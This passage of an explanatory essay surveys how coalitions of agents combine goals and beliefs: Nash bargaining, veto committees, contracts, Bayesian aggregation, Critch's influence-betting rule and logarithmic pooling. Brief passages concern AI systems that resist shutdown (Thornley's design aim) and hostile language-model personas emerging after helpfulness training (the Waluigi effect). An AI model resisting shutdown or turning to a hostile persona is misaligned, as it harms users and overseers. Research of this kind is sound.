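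These problems of honesty and enforcement would also affect many other agreements. The reader had said he was more sympathetic to objections about imperfect information. Ngo regards such problems as evidence that the expected-utility model leaves out something basic about coalitions. The cake example alone doesn't establish that, but it does show that the members may have to keep a promise that no longer benefits one of them.

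### Garrabrant's case for multiplying

Sometimes no division of resources can satisfy every member. Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory, imagines two AI systems, one that wants paperclips and one that wants staples. Each scores 1 if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. If they merged into a system that maximised the sum of their scores, it would pursue whichever goal had the better chance of success, even if the difference was tiny. The system with the slightly worse chance would therefore refuse to merge. A reader proposed that the two systems hand over their resources, toss a coin that both trust, and build a system that pursues only the winner's goal.

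The mathematician Scott Garrabrant thinks a rational group can prefer such a toss to either of its results. *Coalitional agency* credits his arguments as a significant influence on Ngo's view that bargains needn't satisfy the usual axioms. In place of the sum, Garrabrant favours the bargaining solution that John Nash proposed, which multiplies the members' gains. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are what two members would get without an agreement, they choose the deal that maximises

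(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂),

where the utilities are expected utilities. Members who count for more can have their gains raised to a higher power.

Multiplying utilities means the members don't need to compare their utility scales. If someone multiplies all of Alice's utilities by ten, every product becomes ten times larger and the same deal wins. Garrabrant illustrates the danger of adding utilities instead with the example of Cookie Monster, who gets a "bazillion" units of utility from each cookie and would therefore take almost everything. Multiplying still requires the members to agree on the zero points, meaning what would happen without a deal.

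Suppose Alice and Bob can choose between an outcome worth 10 to Alice and 0 to Bob and one worth 0 to Alice and 10 to Bob, and would get nothing without an agreement. The product of their gains is 0 for either outcome. A fair coin flip between the two gives each person an expected gain of 5, for a product of 25, so the pair strictly prefers the flip.

This breaks the independence axiom. Suppose A is worth (10, 1) and B is worth (1, 9). Their products are 10 and 9, so the pair prefers A. If each option is then mixed half and half with A, A stays the same, with a product of 10, but B becomes (5.5, 5), with a product of 27.5. The pair now prefers the mixture that contains B. Peter Diamond challenged independence in 1967, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list his paper among the objections to Harsanyi's premises.

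Garrabrant uses a married couple to explain why he thinks this is reasonable. Alice wants to move to Atlanta and Bob wants to move to Boston. Bob cares more, so they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But Bob has an 80 per cent chance of getting a wonderful job in California, and Alice likes California about as much as Boston. They agree to go to California if he gets the job. If he doesn't, they will go to Atlanta, because Bob already gains so much from the plan. The numbers below are one way to fill in the story. They measure gains over having no agreement, with California worth 2 to Alice and 10 to Bob.

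| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.2 | 18.0 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2.0 | 8.8 | 17.6 |

The couple prefers Boston to Atlanta, but adding the same 80 per cent chance of California to both reverses the preference.

The standard criticism is that someone could take money from such a couple. Suppose Bob doesn't get the job, and an outsider offers to change their destination from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. If they now think only about the two cities, they will pay for a plan they rejected when it was free. Garrabrant answers that they won't pay. They chose Atlanta because of how well Bob would do if he got the job, and they see no reason to forget this when he doesn't get it. Garrabrant describes their preference for fairness as one that takes account of what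 might have happened.

He would also apply this to agreements that nobody made. Suppose they had planned only for California and never discussed what to do if the job fell through. He thinks they could still choose Atlanta because they would have agreed to it. This is harder to accept, since Bob has promised nothing and the couple may disagree about what they would have agreed to.

Some of Garrabrant's readers thought the couple could do better with insurance. Bob could promise that if he doesn't get the job, they will move to Boston and he will more than make it up to Alice. Garrabrant grants that the couple should maximise a sum if they can transfer utility freely at a fixed rate, but he assumes that nothing Bob could offer would compensate Alice efficiently for where she lives. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* gives an example in which the members can pay each other. Nash's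 rule gives Alice and Bob each a share of some tokens. They could both do better if Bob took all the tokens and paid Alice for hers, but Nash's rule finds the best deal only among the options the members have thought to include.

Others defended the independence axiom by describing the outcomes in more detail. "Boston after agreeing on Atlanta" is a different outcome from plain "Boston", since it includes a broken promise and an upset Alice. One reader proposed a single utility function for the couple that depends on whether Bob gets the job. Such a function can reproduce their choices, but if outcomes may include everything that could have happened instead, the axiom rules out almost nothing and is a weak test of rationality.

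Another objection is that the result depends on when the couple bargains. They choose Atlanta as the fallback if they bargain before they hear about the job, but Boston if they wait and the news is bad. According to *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, the economist Roger Myerson proved in 1981 that maximising a sum is the only bargaining solution that avoids this dependence. Members who maximise a fixed sum therefore get the same result whether they settle their future disputes now or later.

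Garrabrant's and Harsanyi's views are closer than this dispute suggests. The couple's plan is a Pareto-optimal bargain, so it also maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. If Alice's utility counts about 3.7 times as much as Bob's, California comes first, Atlanta second and Boston third, and an ordinary expected-utility maximiser would follow exactly the plan they agreed on. If Atlanta and Boston had been the only options, Nash's rule would have matched a weight of only 2, and the couple would have chosen Boston. The couple breaks the independence axiom only when we compare its choices in these two bargains. Once it has made one bargain and sticks to it, an observer who saw only its later choices could take it for one of Harsanyi's groups.

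Whether such a coalition has a fixed utility function therefore depends on how much its members settle at the start. One of Garrabrant's critics would call Nash's rule a mechanism for collective decisions and reserve the word "preferences" for expected-utility maximisers. By that definition, many coalitions would have no preferences of their own while they are still bargaining, even though they can act perfectly well.

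### When every member has a veto

A coalition can also let every member block any change it dislikes, without using weights or products. John Wentworth, who studies the theory of agency, argued in 2019 that committees of this kind are a better model of many systems than a single utility function. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) illustrates how vetoes work with its own authors, John and David, sharing a pizza. They have these utilities for the toppings.

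| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Sometimes someone offers John and David a different pizza in exchange for the one they have, and they accept only if both prefer it. They will swap mushroom for pepperoni. But John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes the reverse, so they keep whichever of the two they already have. The same happens with anchovy and pepperoni.

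The pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom but doesn't rank either against anchovy. Its preferences are therefore incomplete, and no utility function can represent them. The unranked options can't be treated as equally good, because mushroom and pepperoni would then both have the same utility as anchovy, and so the same utility as each other.

Incomplete preferences look harmless because nobody can charge the pair for a series of swaps that leads back to where it started. Every swap it accepts makes both John and David better off, so it never returns to a pizza it has given up. In 2019 Wentworth also argued the converse, that for any preferences without cycles over a finite number of options, a large enough committee with vetoes can have exactly those preferences. His main example was a financial market, where traders won't agree to redistribute their wealth among themselves and the market's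 behaviour depends on who is rich. He suggested that people might also have inner parts that each block certain changes.

The preferences of such a committee don't determine everything it does. If John and David have no pizza and must choose between mushroom and anchovy, they can't decide which to order by vetoes alone.

Members that are themselves coalitions may have incomplete preferences. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, extend Harsanyi's result to this case. They represent each member by a set of utility functions rather than a single one, and they require the group to respect agreement even when some members reserve judgement. For each way of picking one utility function per member, the group then has a utility function that is a weighted sum of the ones picked.

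### The contract that removes the vetoes

Wentworth later changed his mind, persuaded by a colleague he calls Nate. Members with vetoes miss out on gains that a contract can secure. Suppose two members expect to receive two offers. One is worth −1 to the first member and +3 to the second, and the other has these values reversed. Each member vetoes the offer that is worth −1 to it, so they get nothing. If they sign a contract beforehand to accept both offers, each gains 2.

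The same applies to their choice of pizza. If they switch from mushroom to anchovy, David gains 2 and John loses 1. If they then switch from anchovy to pepperoni, John gains 2 and David loses 1. If each gives up one veto, they can move from mushroom to pepperoni, and each ends up 1 better off. This also gives them a complete ranking, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

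The contract has to allow for offers that might not arrive. Suppose the offer worth (−1, +3) is certain to come, but the one worth (+3, −1) has only a 20 per cent chance. If the members promise to accept both, the first expects −1 + 0.2 × 3 = −0.4 and won't sign. They can instead draw lots when they sign, so that the first member gives up its veto with a probability of only 40 per cent, while the second always gives up its own. The first then expects −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2 and the second expects 1.2 − 0.2 = 1, so both gain again.

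Wentworth and Lorell generalise this trick to any three options where the group prefers B to A but cannot rank C against either. The members can draw lots over whether to rank C above A and whether to rank B above C. Raising the first probability makes the group end up with C more often, and raising the second makes it end up with C less often. With the right balance, C comes up exactly as often as before, and the only change is that the group sometimes gets B instead of A, which every member prefers. If there are no three options like this, the group already behaves like a utility maximiser. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the members have an incentive to keep making contracts until the whole group has a single utility function.

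Wentworth and Lorell are open about how much they assume. The members must agree about which offers are likely. Otherwise they may not find odds that suit them both, although they might then bet with each other. John and David look only one step ahead when they trade, but far ahead when they sign the contract. The argument also ignores that they might accept a mushroom pizza just to trade it later to a vegetarian for a sausage one. Wentworth and Lorell think a version based on what each pizza is worth in future trades would fix this. They also assume that the members can make any contract they like and that bargaining doesn't break down.

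### Who disputes it

The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives the most detailed reply in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*. He hopes to use incomplete preferences to design AI systems that don't resist being switched off. He argues that the loss comes from looking only one step ahead, and proposes a different rule, which he calls Caprice. An agent with several utility functions should reject any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good according to all of them and better according to at least one. It can choose freely among the rest.

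If such an agent has mushroom and knows that it will be able to swap anchovy for pepperoni, it won't keep the mushroom, because pepperoni is better than mushroom on both scales. It avoids the loss without ranking mushroom against anchovy. If it doesn't know about the later offer, it will never find out that it missed something, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. Thornley accepts that a designer who can see further ahead might still complete the agent's preferences.

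Wentworth answered that an agent may look ahead and still not know which offers will come. Thornley replied that the agent can then compare lotteries. Suppose there is only an even chance that pepperoni will be available after anchovy. The agent can compare keeping the mushroom with the lottery it would get by taking the anchovy. If it prefers neither, keeping the mushroom isn't a mistake by its own standards. Similarly, someone who can't rank a career in accountancy against one in music may also be unable to rank accountancy against a gamble that will probably make her a musician but might make her an accountant with an extra dollar.

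Thornley's rule shows that an agent can avoid waste without completing its preferences. But he admits that an agent following it has no particular reason to keep its preferences incomplete, which he considers a serious limitation for his purposes.

His reply also helps a single mind more than a coalition. A single agent that follows Caprice carries out the whole sequence itself. In a coalition, John has to accept the anchovy first and trust David to accept the pepperoni afterwards, when David would rather keep the anchovy. John will veto the anchovy unless something binds David to the plan. A coalition that follows Caprice therefore needs much the same binding promise as one that signs Wentworth and Lorell's contract.

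Some losses can't be compensated. One reader imagines John and David slowly dying on a desert island, where a boat may arrive with room for only one of them. Neither would sign a contract that saves only the other, and the reader expects one of them to kill the other. They could agree to draw lots for an even chance each, but the loser would have a strong reason to break the agreement because no later trade could compensate him.

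Contracts may also cost more than they bring in. Another reader pointed to the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which concerns a buyer and a seller who each know privately what a good is worth to them. In general, no voluntary arrangement without an outside subsidy can ensure that they trade whenever trade would benefit both, because each gains by misstating the value. Parties may also deliberately leave a problem they foresee out of the contract. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2024), in *More is Less*, argue that neither drafting costs nor limited foresight can fully explain such gaps. Their explanation is that the parties use the contract's terms as reference points for judging later outcomes. This counts against the assumption that members will keep adding clauses until they have ranked everything.

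Wentworth and Lorell use their argument to challenge economists, most of whom deny that a real market acts like a single agent. If vetoes leave gains unclaimed, they argue, someone could arrange the missing contracts and charge a fee. One reader who searched the economic literature found no general proof that a market lacks a utility function, so the challenge remains open in theory. But the household studies suggest that even a married couple, with years to reach an agreement and much to gain from one, may not complete its contract.

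## Combining the members' beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem and the contracts that replace vetoes both rely on the members agreeing about the odds, but real partners often disagree. One owner of a farm may expect a wet summer and the other a dry one, and they may still disagree after hearing each other's reasons. For the farm to act as one agent, it needs a way to make decisions when its owners' beliefs differ.

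### Why one set of beliefs and one set of goals will not do

We can find out what a person or a group believes by offering bets. Someone who would rather win a prize if it rains tomorrow than if it stays dry must think that rain is more likely.

Suppose Alice thinks the chance of rain is 0.9 and Bob thinks it is 0.1. They are offered a book that only Alice wants, and must choose whether to win it if it rains or if it stays dry. Alice prefers to win it if it rains, and Bob doesn't mind either way. Harsanyi's strong form of unanimity then requires the pair to prefer winning the book if it rains, which implies that the pair considers rain more likely than not. If they are offered the same choice for a record that only Bob wants, the pair must prefer winning it if it stays dry, which implies that the pair considers rain less likely than not. No single probability of rain is consistent with both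 preferences.

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*, proved the general result. Suppose that the members and the group all maximise expected utility, each with their own probabilities, and that some outcome counts as zero for everyone. Unanimity makes the group's expected utility a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, much as in Harsanyi's theorem. Now take an option that gives outcome *x* in one state of the world *s* and the zero outcome in every other state. The group's value for this option must satisfy

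*p*(*s*) × *u*(*x*) = *w*₁ *p*₁(*s*) *u*₁(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ *p*ₙ(*s*) *u*ₙ(*x*),

where *p* and *u* are the group's probability and utility, and *p*₁ and *u*₁ are the first member's. The left side multiplies one belief by one goal, and the equation has to hold for every state and every outcome at once. A sum of several such products usually doesn't reduce to a single product. It does if all the weights except one are zero, but then the group merely copies one member.

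Mongin shows that weaker forms of unanimity do lead to this kind of dictatorship if the members' probabilities or utilities are "affinely independent", meaning that no member's can be obtained by mixing the others'. Under the strong form, given some minimal agreement among the members, even dictatorship fails, and no solution exists unless the members have identical probabilities or identical utilities. Without independence there can be exceptions. Replacing expected utility with another theory of choice doesn't help much. Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, studied a wide class of such theories and found that consistent aggregation was possible only if everyone maximised expected utility and held the same beliefs.

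One might respond that a group shouldn't always respect unanimity. Suppose two neighbours dispute land worth £10,000. They could split it for £5,000 each, or go to court, where the winner takes everything and each pays £2,000 in costs. Each is 90 per cent sure of winning and so expects £7,000 from a trial, so both prefer to go to court. But a trial would leave them with £6,000 between them instead of £10,000, whoever wins. They both prefer it only because they have conflicting beliefs about who will win. Pivato explains in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) that Mongin later traced the impossibility to cases like this, which he called "spurious unanimity".

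Mongin observes that some writers have responded by giving up unanimity and others by no longer requiring the group to be a standard expected-utility maximiser. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler keep expected utility but apply unanimity only where the members agree about the odds. The group can then average its members' utilities and, separately, their beliefs. On this approach, the two neighbours count as a group that gives each of them an even chance of winning in court and prefers to settle.

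This advice is reasonable for a judge or a government deciding on behalf of others, but less convincing for a coalition whose members joined to get what they want. If Alice and Bob average their beliefs, the pair thinks rain and dry weather equally likely, so it doesn't care whether Alice gets her book if it rains and Bob gets his record if it doesn't, or the other way round. But both of them strongly prefer the first arrangement, so a coalition that ignores this leaves them with a bet they would both like to make.

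### Betting influence on the facts

The mathematician Andrew Critch kept unanimity and worked out what the group must then be like. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties, such as two countries or a married couple, who build a machine to act for both of them. They have different goals and different beliefs, and they want a Pareto-optimal plan. He proves that after the machine has made observations *h*, member *i*'s influence must be proportional to

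*w*ᵢ × *P*ᵢ(*h*),

its initial weight multiplied by the probability it gave to those observations.

The reason is fairly simple. Before the machine starts, the parties choose a plan that specifies an action for every possible series of observations. A Pareto-optimal plan maximises some weighted sum of their expected utilities, by the straight-line argument used earlier for bargains, but now each party works out its expected utility with its own probabilities. Each party's expected utility is a sum over all the possible observations, and a given *h* counts in proportion to how likely that party thought it was. Since the plan can specify a different action for each *h*, the machine can deal with each one separately. After *h*, it picks the action *a* that maximises

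*w*₁*P*₁(*h*) × E₁[*u*₁ | *h*, *a*] + *w*₂*P*₂(*h*) × E₂[*u*₂ | *h*, *a*],

where E₁[*u*₁ | *h*, *a*] is the utility the first party expects, by its own beliefs, if the machine does *a* after seeing *h*. If both parties gave *h* the same probability, this factor makes no difference, and with shared beliefs throughout the rule reduces to Harsanyi's.

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights. Their influence becomes 0.5 × 0.9 to 0.5 × 0.1, or 9 to 1, if it rains, and 1 to 9 if it stays dry. Suppose also that, like the couple in Chiappori's model, they have £100 to spend on clothes and divide it according to their influence. Alice gets £90 if it rains and £10 if it doesn't, so she expects 0.9 × £90 + 0.1 × £10 = £82. Bob also expects £82, although there is only £100 to share. Each extra pound is worth less to them, so each values the bet at about £72 for certain, which is still more than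 the £50 each would get from an equal split.

If both members treat each day as independent and keep the same odds, the ratio of their influence rises to 81 to 1 after a second day of rain, or returns to even after a dry one. A member who assigned zero probability to something that then happens permanently loses all influence.

Critch uses the same odds in an example about a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. Each scores a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it splits by colour, giving Alice all of a red cake and Bob all of a green one, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot that maximises a sum of their scores with fixed weights can't give both of them that much. If Alice's weight is below a third,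 it gives Bob the whole cake, whatever the colour. Between a third and two thirds it halves the cake, and above two thirds it gives Alice everything. At exactly a third or two thirds it can choose between two of these actions, but Critch shows that at least one person still does worse than under the split by colour.

Neither of them cares what colour the cake is. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) compares this to a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. Neither bettor would base an important decision on Jackson's birth year, but whoever holds the money has to know it to pay the winner.

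This is why such a group is not an expected-utility maximiser with fixed goals. An ordinary maximiser that sees rain changes its beliefs about the weather but keeps the same utility function. Alice and Bob's group also starts to care more about Alice's clothes. An outsider watching it shop would conclude that its tastes depended on the weather, although neither member's tastes do.

One can still describe the group as a single maximiser by imagining that it is unsure whether the world works as Alice believes and her goals are right, or the world works as Bob believes and his goals are right. The group first treats these as equally likely, and rain counts as evidence for the first. Critch admits that this is unnatural, because it ties what is true to what one ought to want. But he points out that many people feel that observing the world can answer moral questions, and he suggests that a person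 whose mind followed his rule might feel the same.

The right-hand side of Mongin's equation can always count as the group's utility for getting *x* in state *s*, if that utility may vary with the state. The impossibility then disappears, according to *The paradox of the Bayesian experts and state-dependent utility theory*. But under this description, one can no longer tell which part of the group's behaviour comes from its beliefs and which from its goals. A more refined version of the theory gives the group unique probabilities, but an impossibility returns there in a different form.

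Critch assumes the members know each other's beliefs and have already taken them into account. If Alice knows that Bob has seen a forecast, she should want to hear it before she bets against him. Critch suggests she might give up some influence in exchange for it. If the forecast brings them to the same probability, they have nothing left to bet on and their weights don't change.

This bears on the idea that a strong coalition must take in new goals in order to learn. If a coalition using Critch's rule admits a newcomer that predicts events much better than the existing members do, the coalition's goals will gradually become the newcomer's. But if the newcomer can explain what it knows, the others can adopt its beliefs and keep their influence, so the newcomer's goals gain influence only where the members still disagree about what will happen.

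The rule also gives members a reason to lie about their beliefs, a problem that Critch leaves open. If Alice, dividing the £100 with Bob, claims to be only 63 per cent sure of rain, she gets about £86 if it rains and £29 if it doesn't. She prefers this to £90 and £10 because she gives up little if it rains, as she expects, and is better protected if it doesn't. Bob has the same reason to understate his confidence.

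### Treating agents as probability distributions

Critch keeps each member's beliefs separate from its goals, but Lee, Kondor and Ngo merge them in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). Borrowing from active inference, they model an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, where the agent favours the outcomes to which it gives a high probability. For example, an agent that likes cats gives a high probability to seeing itself stroke one, and acts to make that happen. The group is also a distribution over outcomes, so the theory meets Kulveit's demand that a group and its members be the same type of object.

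There are two standard ways to combine distributions, which statisticians call pooling. If *P*ᵢ is member *i*'s distribution and the weights β₁, …, βₙ add up to one, the linear pool is a weighted average,

*P*(*o*) = β₁*P*₁(*o*) + … + βₙ*P*ₙ(*o*).

The logarithmic pool multiplies the members' probabilities instead, each raised to the power of its weight, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

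*P*(*o*) = *P*₁(*o*)^β₁ × … × *P*ₙ(*o*)^βₙ / *Z*.

If two equally weighted members put the chance of rain at 0.9 and 0.5, the linear pool averages these to get 0.7. The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of their odds, 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, which gives 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75. In the logarithmic pool, any member with a positive weight can also veto an outcome by assigning it a probability of zero, which makes the pooled probability zero.

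Lee and colleagues measure a member's welfare by its log score, so an outcome's utility to a member is the logarithm of the probability the member gave it. Taking the weighted sum of the members' utilities, as Harsanyi would, and turning it back into probabilities produces exactly the logarithmic pool. Unlike Critch's rule, the logarithmic pool doesn't reward good predictions, because the members' weights stay the same when they learn that something has happened. In a linear pool, the weights shift just as they do under Critch's rule.

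A member gains by joining if its expected log score is higher when outcomes follow the group's distribution than when they follow its own:

Δᵢ = Σ *P*(*o*) log *P*ᵢ(*o*) − Σ *P*ᵢ(*o*) log *P*ᵢ(*o*) > 0.

Suppose two friends spend nearly every Saturday at a café. On the other Saturdays, one is more likely to go to the cinema and the other to the museum. Giving the friends equal weight produces the following figures.

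| | Cinema | Museum | Café | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First friend alone | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.90 | −0.386 |
| Second friend alone | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.90 | −0.386 |
| Together, logarithmic pool | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.908 | −0.381 each |
| Together, linear pool | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | −0.403 each |

Both friends gain slightly under the logarithmic pool. The first friend goes to the cinema less often than she would alone. She spends some of those Saturdays at the museum, which she likes less, but enough of them at the café to make up for it. Under the linear pool, they go to the café no more often than they would alone, and both lose.

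### When every member can gain

Two outcomes are not enough for this. If the friends can choose only between the café and the cinema, and member *i* goes to the café with probability *x*ᵢ, the gain from joining a group that goes with probability *x* is

Δᵢ = (*x* − *x*ᵢ) × log(*x*ᵢ / (1 − *x*ᵢ)).

A member who favours the café therefore gains only if the group favours it more strongly than she does. But the pooled probability always lies between the two members' probabilities. If one puts the café at 0.6 and the other at 0.9, the pool is about 0.79, so the first gains and the second loses. If one favours the café and the other the cinema, both lose. Lee and colleagues conclude that when two members have different distributions, one can gain from forming a group only if the other loses.

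With three or more outcomes, they show that groups of any size can make every member strictly better off, whatever the weights, as long as no single member has all the weight. Their construction works like the friends' Saturdays. Every member is almost certain of one shared outcome, gives a small probability to a private favourite, and gives a far smaller one to each of the other members' favourites. Multiplying these probabilities nearly eliminates the private favourites, which makes the shared outcome even more likely. The construction uses one more outcome than there are members, but three are enough if some members have identical distributions.

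No linear pool of members with different distributions can benefit every member. A linear pool works like drawing one member by lot and using that member's distribution. Under any member's distribution, that distribution itself has the best expected log score. So whichever member is drawn, the others score no better on average than that member, and those with a different distribution score worse. Over all the draws, the members' weighted average score is lower than it would be if each acted alone, so at least one member must do worse. This also counts against the "random dictator" rule from the pollution simulation.

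Some sets of members can't form a group in which everyone gains, however they are weighted. For example, three friends might each give a probability of 0.9 to a different outing and 0.05 to each of the other two. Each cares only about how often the group chooses her favourite, because she scores the other two equally. She gains only if the group chooses it more than 90 per cent of the time, and the group can do that for at most one of them. A coalition in this model therefore has a reason to turn away a newcomer who strongly favours something the others hardly want. Joining works best for members who already share a favourite and differ over the rest.

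Lee and colleagues also ask whether one could make everyone gain by copying a member several times and changing each copy slightly. Their summary says that this is impossible, but the theorem in their appendix has narrower conditions. It fixes a group distribution *P* that gives every outcome a positive probability, and gives each member the distribution

*P*ᵢ(*o*) = *P*(*o*) × exp(ε*h*ᵢ(*o*)) / *Z*ᵢ,

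where *h*ᵢ describes how the member differs from the group and ε is the size of the difference. For every outcome, the weighted sum of the *h*ᵢ must be zero, so that the members still pool to *P*. Then, unless the covariance of *h*ᵢ and log *P* under *P* is zero for every member, the members cannot all strictly gain once ε is small enough.

The proof compares the members' first-order gains or losses. Member *i*'s gain is −ε times its covariance, and the weighted sum of the covariances is zero. If any covariance differs from zero, at least one must be positive, and that member loses. A member is therefore worse off for joining if it leans further than the group towards outcomes the group already thinks likely.

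The exception covers the two friends. They differ only over the cinema and the museum, which are equally likely in the pool, so both covariances are zero. Even near-copies can gain in this case. If the friends' probabilities are (0.051, 0.049, 0.90) and (0.049, 0.051, 0.90), each one's expected score still rises by about 0.00001. The theorem therefore rules out most groups of near-copies, but not all. It doesn't apply to members who differ a lot, as the paper notes.

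### Splitting an agent into parts

A theory of minds within minds should also work when we divide a member into smaller members. The group's distribution meets this requirement. If several parts have distributions that pool to the first friend's distribution, and weights that add up to hers, replacing her with those parts doesn't change the group's choices.

Joining a group can benefit a member but harm one of its parts. Suppose the first friend consists of two equally weighted parts, with probabilities of about (0.072, 0.003, 0.925) and (0.055, 0.236, 0.709) for the cinema, the museum and the café. These pool to her own probabilities, (0.07, 0.03, 0.90). When she joins the second friend, her expected score rises, but the first part's falls from about −0.28 to −0.46. This part scores very badly when the group goes to the museum, and the group goes there more often than the part would alone.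 Lee and colleagues prove that this can happen in general. One can always choose a part that gives some outcome so little probability that any group which sometimes produces that outcome is terrible for it. A second part that likes the outcome more can offset the first, so that the pooled probabilities stay the same. So joining a firm may make a person better off while making some part of her, if she has parts, much worse off.

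The same freedom creates a problem for anyone who hopes to discover sub-agents this way. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome a positive probability is the logarithmic pool of as many different distributions as one likes. One can choose the weights in advance, as long as at least two are positive. To split *P* into two equally weighted parts, for example, one can pick almost any distribution *Q* as the second part, and the first is then proportional to *P*²/*Q*.

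For example, suppose someone has coffee for breakfast on 50 per cent of mornings, tea on 30 per cent and juice on 20 per cent. One might guess that she contains a juice lover with probabilities of (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) for coffee, tea and juice. The other part would then have probabilities of about (0.77, 0.18, 0.05), and pooling the two gives exactly her habits. But she could equally contain a tea lover, or a part that has no preference among the drinks. Lee and colleagues also show that one can specify some of the parts beforehand and always find others to complete the set. Such a decomposition would exist whatever she drank, so its existence is no evidence that she has sub-agents.

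A stricter rule would count only decompositions in which every part strictly gains. This excludes some distributions, including every distribution over two outcomes and any that makes all outcomes equally likely. Lee and colleagues show that if a distribution has such a decomposition, all sufficiently similar distributions have one too. But the rule still allows a loaded three-sided die that lands on its faces with probabilities of 0.046, 0.046 and 0.908 to be split into the two friends, both of whom gain, even though nobody thinks the die contains two agents.

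### Helpful and hostile personas

Lee and colleagues apply their theory to language models, which assign probabilities to possible continuations of a text. They treat a model's "personas" as parts whose probabilities are pooled to give its overall distribution, and try to explain the Waluigi effect, named after the rival of Nintendo's hero Luigi. After a model is trained to be helpful, it can become easier to elicit the opposite behaviour from it.

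Suppose that training increases the weight of the helpful persona, Luigi, but may change the model's overall behaviour only slightly. Something then has to offset Luigi's extra weight. Under the inequality that Lee and colleagues prove, either personas that pull against Luigi can gain weight, or other personas that pull in Luigi's direction can lose it.

The paper concludes that raising Luigi's weight must also raise Waluigi's if Waluigi is the only persona opposed to Luigi and no persona on Luigi's side loses weight. But the weights must add up to one, so under these conditions Waluigi's weight has to fall, and the model's behaviour then changes by more than the limit allows. The conditions contradict each other, so this special case never occurs. The general inequality still holds, but it doesn't show that strengthening a helpful persona must strengthen a hostile one.

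In a further theorem, Lee and colleagues argue that deliberately bringing out the hostile persona, Waluigi, and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than reinforcing the helpful persona alone, when both methods may change the model by the same small amount. They describe the whole analysis as a theoretical baseline "rather than as an immediate mechanistic identification claim about any particular model". Its personas need not correspond to anything that people could interpret or locate in a real network.

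### Whether the log score measures welfare

All these results about gains depend on the log score. Lee and colleagues chose it because developers train language models to give a high log-probability to the text in their training data. But that training changes the model's probabilities to fit the text, whereas the definition of gaining by joining keeps the member's probabilities fixed and counts a gain when the outcomes move closer to what the member already favoured. A weather forecaster can earn a good log score by predicting rain accurately without being better off when it rains.

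Active inference offers a better defence, because it treats an agent's goals as predictions that it acts to make true. Even so, the log score is a strange measure of what an agent wants. Someone who eats pasta on 60 per cent of evenings and rice on the rest has an expected score of −0.673, but she would score −0.511 if she ate pasta every night. On this measure, she would be better off without rice, although she may eat both because she likes variety. The measure also can't represent an agent that expects one thing and hopes for another.

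When Lee and colleagues let welfare differ from the log score, everyone can gain even with only two outcomes. Suppose Alice is almost certain of rain but wants sunshine, while Bob is almost certain of sunshine but wants rain. Their equally weighted pool gives rain and sunshine even chances, so by the general definition both gain from joining. But they gain only because the group's forecast gives the weather each of them wants a higher probability than their own forecast did. This is a benefit only if the group's distribution determines what happens.

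The comparison with acting alone raises a more serious difficulty. On her own, the first friend chooses her Saturday outing at random, going to the café 90 per cent of the time. If she could choose deliberately, she would always go there and score log 0.90, or −0.105. No group could improve on that, because no outing has a higher score for her. She gains from joining only because in the model she acts at random when alone. Whether a member should join may depend on what it could achieve alone, since a strong member might do better to stay out of a group that a weak one would gain from joining, even if the group mostly ignored the weak one's wishes. Nash's rule includes what each member could achieve without an agreement, but a distribution over outcomes does not.

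## What keeps the agreement in force

In Garrabrant's story, Alice and Bob both gained by agreeing on Atlanta as their fallback. But once Bob learns that he won't get the job in California, he would rather move to Boston, and he no longer gains anything by keeping the agreement. A company that backed out of such an agreement might face a lawsuit, and Hobbes's sovereign would punish subjects who broke theirs. No outside authority enforces agreements between the goals within a mind, so something else has to keep those agreements in force.

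### Bargaining over procedures

In 2025, Ngo proposed that sub-agents choose agreements they will have little reason to break. They would bargain over a method of making decisions rather than over outcomes, and choose an incentive-compatible method, meaning one where no sub-agent gains by being dishonest.

His main example is "I cut, you choose". Alice cuts a cake in two and Bob takes the piece he prefers. If Alice cuts pieces she values equally, she is sure to get half by her own measure, and Bob gets at least half by his. Neither has to tell the other how much they like cake, which they would have to do to set up a weighted sum.

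People can sometimes exploit even this procedure. Suppose the cake is half chocolate and half vanilla. Alice likes both equally, and she knows that Bob cares only about chocolate. She can put slightly more than half of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. Bob takes the piece with more chocolate, and Alice gets almost three quarters of the cake. But Bob still gets more than half of the chocolate, so he has less reason to leave the agreement than if he had lost a coin toss for the whole cake.

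Ngo lists several other simple procedures, such as giving each sub-agent sole charge of one kind of decision, or letting one sub-agent choose which of the others decides. These procedures also work for problems that nobody thought of during the bargaining. But a procedure may have no beliefs or goals of its own, which was also Kulveit's complaint about voting. Ngo therefore also starts with an active-inference agent and asks how it could cope with competing parts. He suggests one mechanism for its beliefs, one for its actions and one for its values.

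### Markets, auctions and ballots

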